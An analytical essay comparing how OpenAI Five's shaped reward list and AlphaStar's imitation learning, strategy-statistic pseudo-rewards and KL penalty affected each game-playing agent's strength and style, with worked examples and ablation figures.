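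The reward list alone can't explain the change, because it was almost the same in June 2018 as in the final paper. Over the same period, OpenAI raised team spirit and the discount horizon, doubled the size of the network's memory, and removed several restrictions on the game. OpenAI (2019) reports that the agent had about 10,000 years of self-play experience by August 2018 and 45,000 by April 2019, and says the extra training is why the agent could beat OG.

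### Group fights

The reward list makes a successful fight attractive. If a last hit is worth 0.40, a kill that brings 300 gold and 300 experience is worth as much to the team as 12 last hits when the victim starts at full health, or 7 if the victim's return to life counts as healing. But the game already gives a lot of gold for kills, since 300 gold is as much as seven or eight creeps bring. The list therefore strengthened an existing incentive by at most a moderate amount.

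The short horizon at the start of training probably had a larger effect. With a horizon of 60 seconds, the later benefits of gold counted for almost nothing, so collecting it was worth little more than its shaped reward. As OpenAI lengthened the horizon, gold gained value from the fights and towers it would later help to win. This fits the agent's shift towards collecting resources when behind, but OpenAI never tested the connection.

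Self-play is another likely cause. An agent that favors group fights trains against copies that favor them too, so it rarely faces a team that avoids them. It could then lack a good response to human opponents who avoided them.

OpenAI attributed the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to its extra couriers, not to its rewards. Until mid-August 2018, the team had five invulnerable couriers that constantly delivered healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have gone home to recover. The rules then changed to a single courier, and the agent had trained that way for only six days when it played at The International.

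The choice of heroes may also have favoured group attacks. In a Reddit Q&A that gwern archived, a member of the OpenAI team said that it first chose the heroes that seemed easiest to learn, such as ranged heroes with simple abilities. Readers of Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn From OpenAI* (2019), an analysis of the OG games on a Dota 2 statistics site, argued that the pool left out heroes who defend towers well against a group of five. This is only an opinion from players, but it is plausible, and the agent never had to show that its group attacks worked against those heroes.

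### Who got the gold

Human teams usually give most of their gold to one or two "core" heroes, who benefit most from items, while "support" heroes receive little. In June 2018, OpenAI noticed that its agent gave supports unusually large amounts of early gold and experience, which let the team reach its full strength sooner.

Dotabuff also reported that in the OG games, ten months later, OpenAI Five spread gold and levels much more evenly than human teams and had no badly underequipped supports. The better-equipped heroes pulled ahead later, but never by as much as in human games. Berner and colleagues, by contrast, describe an agent that learned to concentrate its resources. Both accounts can be true if the final agent concentrated gold more than its earlier versions did but less than professionals do.

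A low team spirit would explain an even spread of gold, though the timing doesn't fit neatly. Each hero would keep most of the reward for its own last hits and so have a reason to compete for them. With fully shared reward, the team earns the same reward whoever kills a creep, so who should take the kill depends only on who can make better use of the gold. But the June 2018 agent finished training with a team spirit of 0.97 and still gave its supports a lot of gold.

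The horizon is a more promising explanation, since a core hero's advantage from gold comes late in the game and OpenAI had not yet extended the horizon to its final length. The hero pool also matters, because the June matches used only the same five heroes on both sides, which gave the agent far fewer combinations from which to learn who needed gold most.

### Moving between lanes

Early in the game, human players usually stay in one area of the map, while OpenAI Five moved its heroes between lanes much more often. According to Dotabuff, any hero, core or support, started looking to attack in another lane at around level three. The team would gather three heroes against two opponents, kill one of the two, and then repeat this on the other side of the map.

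Here the reward encourages good strategy. A kill earns roughly as much reward as a minute of perfect last-hitting by one hero, and the heroes who stay behind still collect the experience in the lane. Dotabuff made a similar argument from the game's economy alone and compared the style to that of CDEC, a human team that came second at the 2015 world championship. CDEC's players had no shaped reward, so the behaviour can arise without one.

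OpenAI's random lane assignments could also have encouraged the agent to move its heroes around more, because they made it practise with many different arrangements of heroes. But OpenAI did not report whether the agents it trained without random assignments moved their heroes around less.

Shared reward probably made this movement easier, because a hero with a team spirit near 1 loses little reward by leaving a creep to help a teammate. Players noticed this willingness to help. Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the agent, called it "five selfless players" in 2018. In April 2019, the commentator Sheever played alongside copies of the agent and said one of them gave its life for her. By then, the agent had trained with fully shared reward for months, though only with copies of itself as teammates.

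### Fights at low health

Human players tend to be careful when their hero has low health. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five seemed precise in choosing when a low-health hero should risk an attack.

A better explanation for this than the health reward is that the agent received every visible unit's exact health at each step, whereas a human has to estimate whether a hero will survive the next attack. Dotabuff attributed much of the win over OG to this kind of calculation. The health reward alone should make a hurt hero more cautious, because it takes away more for each point of damage the closer a hero is to death.

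Reaction time probably mattered less by 2019. In June 2018, the agent reacted in about 80 milliseconds on average, a figure that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. By the final paper, the average was 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 that people take to react to something they see in a laboratory test. The agent still fought precisely at low health after this change, so exact information is the more likely cause of that precision.

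### Using abilities and items at once

OpenAI Five used its strongest abilities, which take a long time to recharge, more readily than human players, who often save them in case a better opportunity comes. It also used up items more readily.

Discounting rewards and weighting them by game time give an agent some reason to act early. But using an ability early can also be good play, because the ability starts recharging sooner and may be ready again for the next fight.

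The system's design partly explains how OpenAI Five used items. The reward for gold does not fall when a hero spends it, and a hand-written program automatically bought replacements for used healing items until a certain time in the game. Using an item therefore brought the agent no immediate penalty. In the Reddit session, an OpenAI team member added that heroes often used an unwanted item straight away because their inventory was full.

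The same session gives another example of how hard it is to infer intentions from play. The agent sometimes placed four wards (items that reveal part of the map) in the same spot. The team suspected that the heroes were dropping wards to make room for more valuable items. The lack of a reward for vision might also explain the behaviour, but one team member thought the agent had placed wards much better in August 2018, when the reward list had no entry for vision either.

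### Weak last-hitting

Last-hitting is one of the few skills that the shaped reward credits directly, in addition to the gold it brings. Even so, Blitz estimated in mid-2018 that OpenAI Five was only about as good at it as the median player. OpenAI's one-on-one bot, which was also rewarded for last hits, was close to the theoretical maximum at last-hitting.

One difference was that OpenAI Five played as a team. With a team spirit near 1, a hero keeps only about a fifth of the reward for its own last hit. Heroes who group together to attack towers also have less time for creeps. Timing could also be a factor. A last hit has to land in the short moment when a creep is almost dead, but the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame. OpenAI let it delay an action by up to three frames to time it more precisely, but Berner and colleagues found that it never learned to use this option well.

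The weakness shows that rewarding something was not enough to make the agent good at it. It also makes it unlikely that the agent pursued the most frequent reward and neglected everything else, at least in 2018.

### Buying heroes back

A dead hero normally has to wait to return to the game, but its player can pay gold to bring it back at once. Human teams usually save this "buyback" for important moments late in the game. Against OG, OpenAI Five started buying back most of its heroes immediately from about level nine, often just to resume killing creeps. Brockman said on Twitter that people in test games often laughed at these buybacks and then lost, according to Eloti Designs' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*.

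The reward list may explain OpenAI Five's use of buybacks. Paying for a buyback does not reduce the agent's reward, and a hero who returns sooner has more time to earn gold and experience. If OpenAI had rewarded changes in net worth instead, a 500-gold buyback would have reduced the reward by 3 points, as much as seven or eight last hits add. Under the actual reward, spending the gold still lowers later rewards through weaker items and lost fights, but discounting and game-time weighting shrink those losses. Player.One reports a similar explanation from Brockman, who said that the agent generally preferred tactics with short-term gains.

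There are also good reasons to think early buybacks helped. Dotabuff pointed out that gold was spread evenly across the team, so no single buyback was very expensive. Most of the heroes could also kill creeps quickly after returning, which kept pressure on all three lanes. Self-play may have strengthened the habit, since being a hero short is riskier against opponents who always return at once.

Irpan (2019) left open whether early buybacks have real value or whether the agent was "just playing weird". Brockman's observation doesn't settle this, because by 2019 the agent won almost all its games, whether or not its buybacks were sensible. OpenAI could easily have tested this directly by blocking early buybacks for one of two identical copies of the agent and counting the wins, but it has published no such result.

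The agent did not pick up its buyback habit during the months when heroes trained mostly on their own rewards. A hand-written program made the buyback decisions until December 14, 2018, and OpenAI had already raised team spirit to 1 by the time the agent began learning to make them itself. Some human advice was also involved. Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", without explaining how they used it.

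When OpenAI first gave the agent control of buybacks in every training game at once, the agent made worse decisions than the program that had controlled them before. Allies and enemies both misused buybacks, and the agent began adapting the rest of its strategy to such games, which would have lowered its overall skill. OpenAI avoided this by giving the agent control in only a few games at first and slowly raising the share to 100%.

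### Habits that depend on the order of training

The buyback problem shows that what an agent learns can depend on when it first encounters a part of the game. Berner and colleagues discuss this under "Learning path dependency", using the example of Divine Rapier, the item that lowered Rerun's rating but not OpenAI Five's. Both agents had the same reward list but different training histories, which may or may not explain the difference.

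OpenAI saw similar problems with other new actions. An agent could quickly conclude that an action was bad and stop trying it, so it never found the few situations where the action helped. It could also forget skills that depended on the action. Avoiding an action may therefore look like an effect of the reward, even though the agent might have found a better option under the same reward if the action had been introduced at another time.

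Rerun and OpenAI Five trained separately, but as Rerun improved, its predictions of who was winning the first OG game came to match OpenAI Five's. The two agents seem to have learned to judge a game in similar ways. They shared the same reward list, so we can't tell from this whether a different list would have led to the same judgement.

### What a proper test would need

To find out how the reward affected style, researchers would have to train several agents from scratch with different reward lists and keep everything else the same, including team spirit, horizon, heroes and hand-written programs. For example, one list could replace the reward for gold with one for net worth, and another could remove the reward for last hits. Each list would need several runs, because two agents could differ by chance.

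The researchers would need to decide in advance what to measure. They could count last hits in the first ten minutes, lane changes, buybacks before minute 20, and the share of the team's gold held by its richest hero. They would also have to compare agents of equal skill, since OpenAI Five's style changed as it improved. Otherwise, a difference in style between an agent rated 155 and one rated 250 could come from either the reward or the gap in ability.

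Self-play adds another difficulty, because agents adapt to opponents that share their habits. Every agent should therefore play the same set of outside opponents, including some that avoid fights. Repeating the test with more heroes would show whether the group attacks depended on OpenAI's pool of 17. In small-scale runs, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%.

The main obstacle is compute. Small runs take about a week, but they produce agents that play well below the level of the one whose style professionals described. Three full runs for each of two reward lists, each as large as Rerun, would take about 900 petaflop/s-days, slightly more than the whole OpenAI Five run. Continuing to train copies of one agent with different lists would take much less compute, and OpenAI used the same method to compare horizons. But each copy would start with the original agent's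 habits, so a trait that survived the change could be either good play or a leftover from earlier training.

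## AlphaStar's build-order and unit-statistic pseudo-rewards

OpenAI's reward list gave each event a fixed value, so a last hit earned the same basic reward in every game. DeepMind's pseudo-rewards instead depended on a human player's strategy, which the training program drew at random. The program rewarded AlphaStar for building the same things as that player, so the same purchase could raise the agent's reward in one game and lower it in the next. For this to work, the network first had to learn from recorded games how people play.

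### Imitating recorded games

Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race on 971,000 replays of games between players rated above 3,500. At each step of a replay, the network received what the player could observe and assigned probabilities to the possible actions. Training increased the probability of the action the player took.

Each action has several parts, such as its type (move, attack, build), the units that carry it out, its target, and how long the agent waits before it looks at the game again. The training loss for each part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A replay contains only one choice per step, so the loss reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that choice. For example, the loss is 1.61 if the network gave 20% to the building the player constructed, and 0.22 if it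 gave 80%.

*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest account of how these costs add up. It describes a much smaller version of AlphaStar, rebuilt from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, which adds six costs, one each for the action type, the delay, whether to queue the action, the selected units, the target unit and the target location.

DeepMind then trained its networks further on 16,000 replays in which the winner had a rating above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against StarCraft's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the resulting agents reached ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg, which on average put them above 84% of human players.

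Networks whose training finished on replays of players rated above 6,200 still played at a rating of about 3,700, probably because small errors add up. When a network makes a move that a strong player would not have made, it reaches a situation that is rarer in the replays, so it has fewer examples to copy and makes more errors. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, had expected this problem to be worse. A game of Go has at most 200 to 250 moves and a game of StarCraft has thousands of decisions, so he assumed that DeepMind would need more human games than Blizzard could provide. He was surprised that Blizzard's games were enough, and guessed that imitation is a stronger method than its known problems suggest.

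At this stage, Vinyals and colleagues mainly wanted a varied policy that covered the complexities of the game, rather than a strong one. Their imitation-trained agents could build every unit and played differently from one game to the next, and later training depended on that variety.

### The strategy statistic z

From each replay, DeepMind also extracted a short summary of what each player had constructed, written z. It has two parts:

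- the build order, which is the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player constructed them
- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, upgrades and effects (such as a storm that damages an area) that were present at some point in the game

During imitation, the network received z as an input from the first step of the game, which gave it information about what the player would do later. Suppose that 70% of players in a certain situation build a second base and 30% build barracks. Without z, the network can do no better than predict those percentages. If barracks are next in z's build order, it can predict barracks with near certainty. By learning to make such predictions, the network also learned to play whatever strategy z described.

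In 10% of cases, DeepMind set z to zero, so the network had to predict the player's action from the game alone. The same network therefore learned to follow a particular strategy when given a real z and to play a mixture of the strategies people use when z is zero.

In a 2020 master's thesis on AlphaStar, DeepMind's David Choi, a co-first author on the AlphaStar paper, writes that z can be seen as an extra part of the agent's first observation, as if the agent had read a plan before the game started.

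The plan, z, leaves out most of what happens in a game. It records the order of only the first twenty items. The paper's definition does not mention when or where a player built something, and the details of the encoding are in supplementary files. The plan also leaves out the result of the game, so z can come from a losing player's game as well as a winner's.

### Why winning was not enough of a reward

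After imitation learning, the agents played against each other for 44 days and learned from the undiscounted match result. With only this reward, an agent would tend to drop any unfamiliar strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the use of air units as an example.

Choi illustrates this with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible and attack an opponent who lacks the right defences. The player has to scout the opponent's defences, construct the series of buildings needed to produce a Banshee, produce it, and research the Cloak upgrade that makes it invisible. The player then has to move the Banshee in and out and switch its invisibility on and off at the right moments. According to Choi, carrying out the plan with any part missing is worse than not trying it, so an agent must discover all of it at once.

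If an agent exploring at random got each of these five stages right in one game out of ten, it would get all five right in one game out of 100,000. In nearly all the other games where it built a Banshee, it would have spent resources on an aircraft that did little damage, so training would make it less likely to build Banshees.

Imitation gives the network some initial ability to build and use Banshees, but the agent can lose that ability later. If its Banshee games go slightly worse than its games with ground units, training on wins and losses will gradually stop it from building Banshees. DeepMind therefore added a reward for following the human plan, which the agent could earn even in a game it lost.

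### Measuring the distance between two build orders

The build-order pseudo-reward depends on the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent carried out. The standard edit distance between two lists is the smallest number of single-item insertions, removals or replacements that turns one list into the other.

In an example with six items instead of 20, a Terran player's build order is worker, depot, barracks, refinery (which collects gas), marine, factory (which builds vehicles). The agent builds worker, depot, worker, barracks, refinery, factory, adding an extra worker and leaving out the marine.

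The usual way to calculate the distance is to fill in a table from the top left, with the agent's order down the side and the human order along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the two orders up to that row and column. If the two items that meet at a cell match, its value is the same as the one diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the smallest of that diagonal value, the value above and the value to the left.

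| Agent's order ↓ / human order → | (nothing) | worker | depot | barracks | refinery | marine | factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| worker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| depot | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| worker | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| barracks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| refinery | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| factory | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

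The bottom right cell gives the distance between the complete orders. It is 2, one for removing the extra worker and one for inserting the missing marine.

A simpler measure would compare the lists position by position. Here it would count three differences, because the extra worker moves the barracks and the refinery one place back, and the refinery takes the marine's position. The problem grows with longer lists. If an agent made one extra worker near the start of a 20-item order and otherwise followed it exactly, almost every later position could differ, although the opening was nearly the same. The edit distance would be only 2, one for the extra worker and one for the last item, which no longer fits into the first 20.

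### Turning the distance into a reward

Vinyals and colleagues write that the pseudo-rewards "measure" these distances, but they do not specify in the paper's Methods when during the game the agent receives them. The table shows two simple possibilities for the same example. In both, the reward after each item equals the drop in distance since the previous item, so it is negative when the distance grows. The first compares the agent's items with the same number of items from the human order, and the second with the whole human order.

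| Agent constructs | Distance to the same number of human items | Reward | Distance to the whole human order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | | 6 | |
| worker | 0 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| depot | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| worker | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| barracks | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| refinery | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| factory | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Total | | −2 | | +4 |

The totals differ by 6, as they would for any other six items the agent might construct. Without discounting, the two versions therefore favour the same build orders, but they differ in how easily the agent can learn from them. In the first version, the agent loses a point for the barracks, which was sensible to construct at that moment and was late only because of the extra worker. The value function has to learn that the mistake happened one step earlier, which is the credit assignment problem again, but over a few steps instead of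 a few thousand.

Both versions reward the agent for the change in a score, like the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proved does not change the optimal policy. But they lack that guarantee, because the agent keeps its total when the game ends. This is necessary because an agent that had to give the reward back would gain nothing overall from following the plan in z, and would have no lasting reason to build Banshees that lost games. With the pseudo-reward, the best play in a training game can be to accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to stay closer to the human plan. DeepMind limited this effect by leaving the pseudo-rewards out of much of the training.

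### Comparing units

The pseudo-reward for the cumulative statistics uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. It suits the cumulative statistics because they are a fixed list of things that were either present or absent. In this example, a human player has won with Banshees and the agent has built siege tanks instead:

| Entry | Human game | Agent's game | Different? |
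|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | yes | yes | no |
| Siege tank | no | yes | yes |
| Starport (builds aircraft) | yes | yes | no |
| Banshee | yes | no | yes |
| Cloak upgrade | yes | no | yes |
| Battlecruiser (a large warship) | no | no | no |

The Hamming distance is 3. It was 4 before the agent had built anything, one for each "yes" in the human game. The marine and the starport each lowered it by one, and the siege tank raised it by one. The agent can still lower the distance by building a Banshee and researching Cloak, but it can't undo the siege tank, since the list records everything present at any time in the game.

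The distance weights all entries equally, so a missing Banshee, on which the whole plan depends, counts as much as a single unplanned tank. It also ignores the number of units, so an agent that builds one Banshee matches the human game as well as one that builds fifteen. Whether the Banshees do any damage doesn't matter either. The pseudo-reward keeps the agent building Banshees, but the agent learns to use them well only from the match result.

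These limits also make the reward hard to exploit, because an agent can't keep accumulating it by prolonging the game. OpenAI Five could earn more reward by killing more creeps for as long as the game lasted, but AlphaStar earns nothing for a second marine, and the number of entries in the list caps the total reward from it. The build-order reward is also capped, because two lists of 20 items can't be more than 20 changes apart.

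### Switching the pseudo-rewards on and off

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25% and was otherwise zero. If the types were drawn independently, and the build order and the cumulative statistics counted as two types, neither was active 56% of the time, exactly one 38%, and both 6%. If DeepMind instead counted units and buildings, effects, and upgrades as separate types, there were four types with the build order, and none was active 32% of the time.

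For between a third and a little over half of its training, depending on how this is counted, AlphaStar's only reward was the game's result. When it also had a pseudo-reward, that reward often covered only one aspect of the human strategy. For example, an agent with a pseudo-reward for the opening alone could follow a human opening and then find its own way to win.

DeepMind trained a separate value function for each pseudo-reward, in addition to the one that predicts the match result, whereas OpenAI added all its rewards into one number per hero. When an agent follows its plan exactly and loses, having separate value functions lets the program compare the result with the expected result and the build order with the expected build order. It then makes some actions less likely because they led to a loss and others more likely because they fitted the plan. A single value function would have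 to predict a sum that depends on which pseudo-rewards are active.

In simplified form, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$L = L_{\text{result}} + w_1 L_{\text{build order}} + w_2 L_{\text{statistics}} + w_3 L_{\text{KL}} - w_4 \, \text{entropy}$$

Each of the first three terms updates both the policy and one value function. The entropy term is standard and keeps the policy somewhat random. The weights w set how much each term counts, and therefore how much an agent would reduce its chance of winning to follow a human plan. Vinyals and colleagues describe the sum in their Methods section but do not give the weights there.

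Liu and colleagues follow the same structure in their reimplementation. They also pass the value function's output b through (2/π) · arctan(πb/2), which keeps it between −1 and +1, the range of possible match results. Their code ran as expected, but they describe the agent's final performance as "not ideal", so the reimplementation shows how the parts fit together rather than how well they work.

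### The KL penalty

The last human influence on the reinforcement learning stage is the KL penalty. At each step, the program compares the agent's action probabilities with those that the supervised policy, the network trained only by imitation, would have given in the same situation. It adds a cost that grows with the difference:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{sup}}(a) \, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{sup}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

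Here $\pi_{\text{sup}}(a)$ is the supervised policy's probability for action a, and $\pi(a)$ is the agent's. Vinyals and colleagues describe the divergence only as "between the supervised and current policy", and the formula follows that order.

Suppose the choice is between a worker, a marine and a second base:

| | Worker | Marine | Second base | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
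| Agent that has changed a little | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.006 |
| Agent that has changed a lot | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.65 |

The penalty for the larger change is about a hundred times that for the smaller one. The penalty is also high when the agent almost stops doing something that humans do often. If the agent lowered the probability of a second base from 20% to 0.1%, that option alone would add 0.2 × ln 200, or 1.06, to the sum. The agent can still move far from human habits if this wins enough games, but small improvements do not outweigh the penalty for a large departure.

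A pseudo-reward depends on what the agent has constructed. The KL penalty also covers how the agent moves its army and when it retreats, because it is computed from the probabilities the agent gives to every kind of action. If two agents have the same build order and units but one controls its army in a way no human would, they get the same pseudo-reward, and only the KL penalty distinguishes them.

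The pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty also train the network differently. To learn from a pseudo-reward, the agent has to work out which earlier actions brought it closer to the plan. The KL penalty doesn't require this, because the program can directly calculate how to change each weight to bring the agent's probabilities closer to those of the supervised policy. As a result, though, the penalty doesn't account for an action's later effects. An agent can stay close to the supervised policy at every step and still build an unusual army, since small shifts in probability add up over thousands of decisions. A pseudo-reward for the cumulative statistics would reflect the difference in the army.

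When z is zero, the agent has no plan to follow and may choose any strategy, but the KL penalty still applies to departures from human action probabilities.

Liu and colleagues argue that AlphaStar relies on human data in too many ways, which makes it more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. They did not test this, and imitation can help exploration, at least early in training, because an agent that never builds Banshees can't discover a new way to use them. The criticism is stronger later in training, when the agent plays better than the people in the replays and what the supervised policy learned from them may hold it back.

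### Which agents followed a plan, and which policy played humans

DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time. Each race had a main agent, which DeepMind wanted to make strong, and three "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. According to the paper's Methods, the main agents received the pseudo-rewards for following a sampled z. The same section also states that the types of agent differ "only" in their opponents, in when the program saved copies of them, and in how often they returned to the supervised policy. Read literally, that would mean the exploiters received the pseudo-rewards too, but the first statement is more specific and probably correct.

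All the agents started from the supervised policy. Main exploiters were reset to it each time a copy of them joined the league, and league exploiters were reset with a probability of 25% each time. Main agents were never reset, so their only sources of human play during the 44 days of training were the KL penalty, the sampled human plans, and what their networks retained from imitation.

DeepMind also used z to create test opponents. It trained 17 agents, each with z fixed to a hand-picked strategy, such as very early aircraft or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base. The main agents never trained against these opponents, so DeepMind could use them to test the main agents against unfamiliar human strategies.

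In the rated games on Battle.net, the agents used the unconditional policy, which is not given a human build order or other plan to follow. DeepMind tested them this way after imitation, after 27 days in the league and after 44 days. The policies with and without a plan share the same network, so the sampled plans affected these games only through what the network had learned from following them in training.

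### What the designers had to know

Choi describes AlphaStar as a general agent "with minimal handcrafting". The statistic z fits this description less well than any other part of AlphaStar's reward. In a manuscript version of their paper, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that guiding exploration with such a variable is a general idea but that "the particular choice of statistics required domain knowledge". They chose openings and units because these matter in StarCraft, and picked distance measures to suit them. For another game, designers would have to decide again which features define a strategy.

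OpenAI's designers had to put a value on each event, whereas DeepMind's had to choose which features of a game to compare. If DeepMind's designers had wrongly thought a unit was useless, the pseudo-reward would not have changed, because human players would still have built that unit and the program would still have rewarded AlphaStar for copying them. But the method can only reward strategies that people have already used. It also needs a large collection of human games, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that this limits imitation learning to fields where one exists.

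### The agents of January 2019

DeepMind used another method to keep its agents varied in an earlier version of AlphaStar. In December 2018, that version won all ten of its games against two professional players, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a result DeepMind announced in January 2019. This version could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and had looser limits than the final version on what it could see and how fast it could act.

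This version also began with imitation, which produced an agent that beat the elite bot in 95% of games. The league then ran for 14 days, and DeepMind gave each agent its own learning objective. An agent might have to beat a specific competitor, or beat a whole range of competitors while building more of a particular unit. DeepMind called extra goals like the unit-building one "internal motivations" and adjusted the objectives during training. The January post does not list the units, give the size of the rewards or mention a strategy statistic.

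The January reward for building more of a certain unit resembles the later pseudo-reward for cumulative statistics, which improved on it in two ways. If the January reward grew with every unit, as its description suggests, an agent could keep earning it by building more of them than it needed. With the Hamming distance, a unit type earns no further reward after its first appearance. The later version also replaced the designers' choice of a unit with complete strategies taken from human games.

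The January objectives also gave each agent its own bias, so variety came from having many agents. MaNa and TLO played opponents drawn from a mixture of the strongest agents in the league, and could face a different style in each game. In the final version, a single main agent for each race had to learn many strategies and switch between them depending on z.

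## What human data did to AlphaStar's strength and strategies

The final AlphaStar used human games in three ways. Its network began by imitating replays, a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation, and pseudo-rewards encouraged it to follow a strategy statistic z taken from a human game. To measure how much strength each added, DeepMind trained smaller agents with some or all of them. It did not run a comparable test on strategies, so the evidence about those comes from unit counts, players who faced the agent, and a Tencent team that rebuilt it.

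### Agents with more and less human data

All the agents in the experiment played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Those that used reinforcement learning trained for up to 10^10 steps, half the time against themselves and half against past versions, with no exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues rated each agent over 11,000 full games against a set of test opponents. The scale starts at 0 for a bot that never acts, so these ratings aren't comparable with AlphaStar's Battle.net ratings of about 6,000.

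| Player | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the statistics z | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data finished 269 points below the very easy bot. The network trained only to imitate people finished 333 points above the elite bot, which DeepMind (2019) placed at about the level of a human player in gold, the third-lowest of Battle.net's seven leagues.

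Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation network instead of from scratch added 871 points. The KL penalty added another 380, and z added 140. Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data critical for good performance, and the table supports that for human data as a whole. But z and its pseudo-rewards account for only about a tenth of the total gain of 1,391 points.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the imitation network's rating by only 84 points, compared with 464 when the KL penalty was added. Without the penalty, the agent may have abandoned strategies that were harder to improve, as in the Banshee example, a process that DeepMind calls a vicious cycle in its October 2019 post. Such an agent could beat copies of itself and still lose to test opponents that play differently. The penalty might also have helped in a simpler way, by stopping the agent from forgetting ordinary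 skills such as moving an army. DeepMind published only these agents' ratings, not the units they built, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Converting the ratings into win rates

Vinyals and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a player rated $r_1$ beats a player rated $r_2$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)/400}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{400}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper treats the two expressions as nearly equal, but they differ noticeably:

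| Comparison | Gap | First expression | Second expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone against no human data | 787 | 88% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning from a human start against imitation alone | 84 | 55% | 58% |
| With the KL penalty against without | 380 | 72% | 83% |
| With z against without | 140 | 59% | 64% |
| All human data against imitation alone | 604 | 82% | 93% |
| No human data against the very easy bot | −269 | 34% | 25% |
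| Imitation alone against the elite bot | 333 | 70% | 80% |

For the last of these, DeepMind also measured win rates directly. The imitation network won 87% of games before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards, both higher than either expression predicts. The usual chess formula has 10 where the paper has e, and with that change a gap of 333 points gives 87%. The e may therefore be a misprint, but a single agreement could be a coincidence, and the paper does not specify which imitation network it rated. With the chess formula, the KL penalty's 380 points would mean winning 90% of games, and z's 140 points would mean winning 69%.

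Whichever version is right, z made a moderate difference, and other parts of the system raised the rating by about as much. Main exploiters raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### Limits of the comparison

Each agent in the experiment added one element to the previous one, so the 140-point gain from z was measured in an agent that already had the KL penalty. Both z and the penalty keep the agent near human play, so their effects probably overlap. If DeepMind had added z first, z might have contributed more than 140 points and the penalty less than 380. DeepMind did not report an agent with z but no penalty, which would have settled this. Adding z also seems to combine two changes, giving the network z as an input and rewarding it for following z, so the pseudo-rewards alone may have contributed less than 140 points.

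The ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. The test set included 17 agents that DeepMind had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies and 40 early agents from the full league, which had started from imitation. An agent that had practised human strategies was therefore better prepared for the test. This suits DeepMind's aim of beating people, but it means the ratings measure strength against human-like play rather than strength in general. The choice of opponents can't explain the poor result of the agent trained without human data, because that agent was also rated well below a built-in bot.

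The runs were short compared with those in the full league, where each agent's training program processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, or 1.9 × 10^11 steps in total. The experiment's 10^10 steps are about a twentieth of that, or a tenth if the experiment's count excludes the second use of each step, because the program used all its data twice. A head start matters most in a short run, so the 871 points probably overstate how much imitation would help after a long one. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 agent without shaped rewards, for example, learned about ten times more slowly but still reached a semi-professional level.

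Longer runs could make z either more or less useful. They give an agent more time to abandon strategies that z was meant to preserve. But following human plans could also hold back an agent that has become better than the people it copies.

With 11,000 games per agent, chance in the test games should shift a rating by only about ten points. The effect of chance in training is harder to judge because DeepMind reports a single rating for each condition. If two identical training runs could differ by 100 points, the gain from z would be much less certain than the other gains.

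The AlphaStar agent trained without human data learned only from wins and losses, with no shaped reward in place of the human data. This is the most important gap in a comparison with OpenAI Five. The 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues did test a shaped reward in StarCraft II, giving baseline agents the change in the Blizzard score at every step. Neither these agents nor those that learned only from the result could learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent. But the baselines were far smaller than AlphaStar, and the Blizzard score is a cruder signal than OpenAI's list of about twenty events. The 2019 experiment therefore shows that human data worked better than learning from wins and losses alone, but not whether it would have worked better than a good shaped reward.

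### Variety in the league

The average mix of Protoss units that DeepMind's agents built changed throughout the 44 days of league training, which Vinyals and colleagues read as a sign of "diverse strategic progression". The exploiters moved quickly through unit combinations, while the main agents' combinations changed less.

These averages are weak evidence that any one agent was versatile. A main agent's average would also change if it dropped one narrow army for another, and an agent that always built the same mixed army would look as varied as one that switched between several pure ones.

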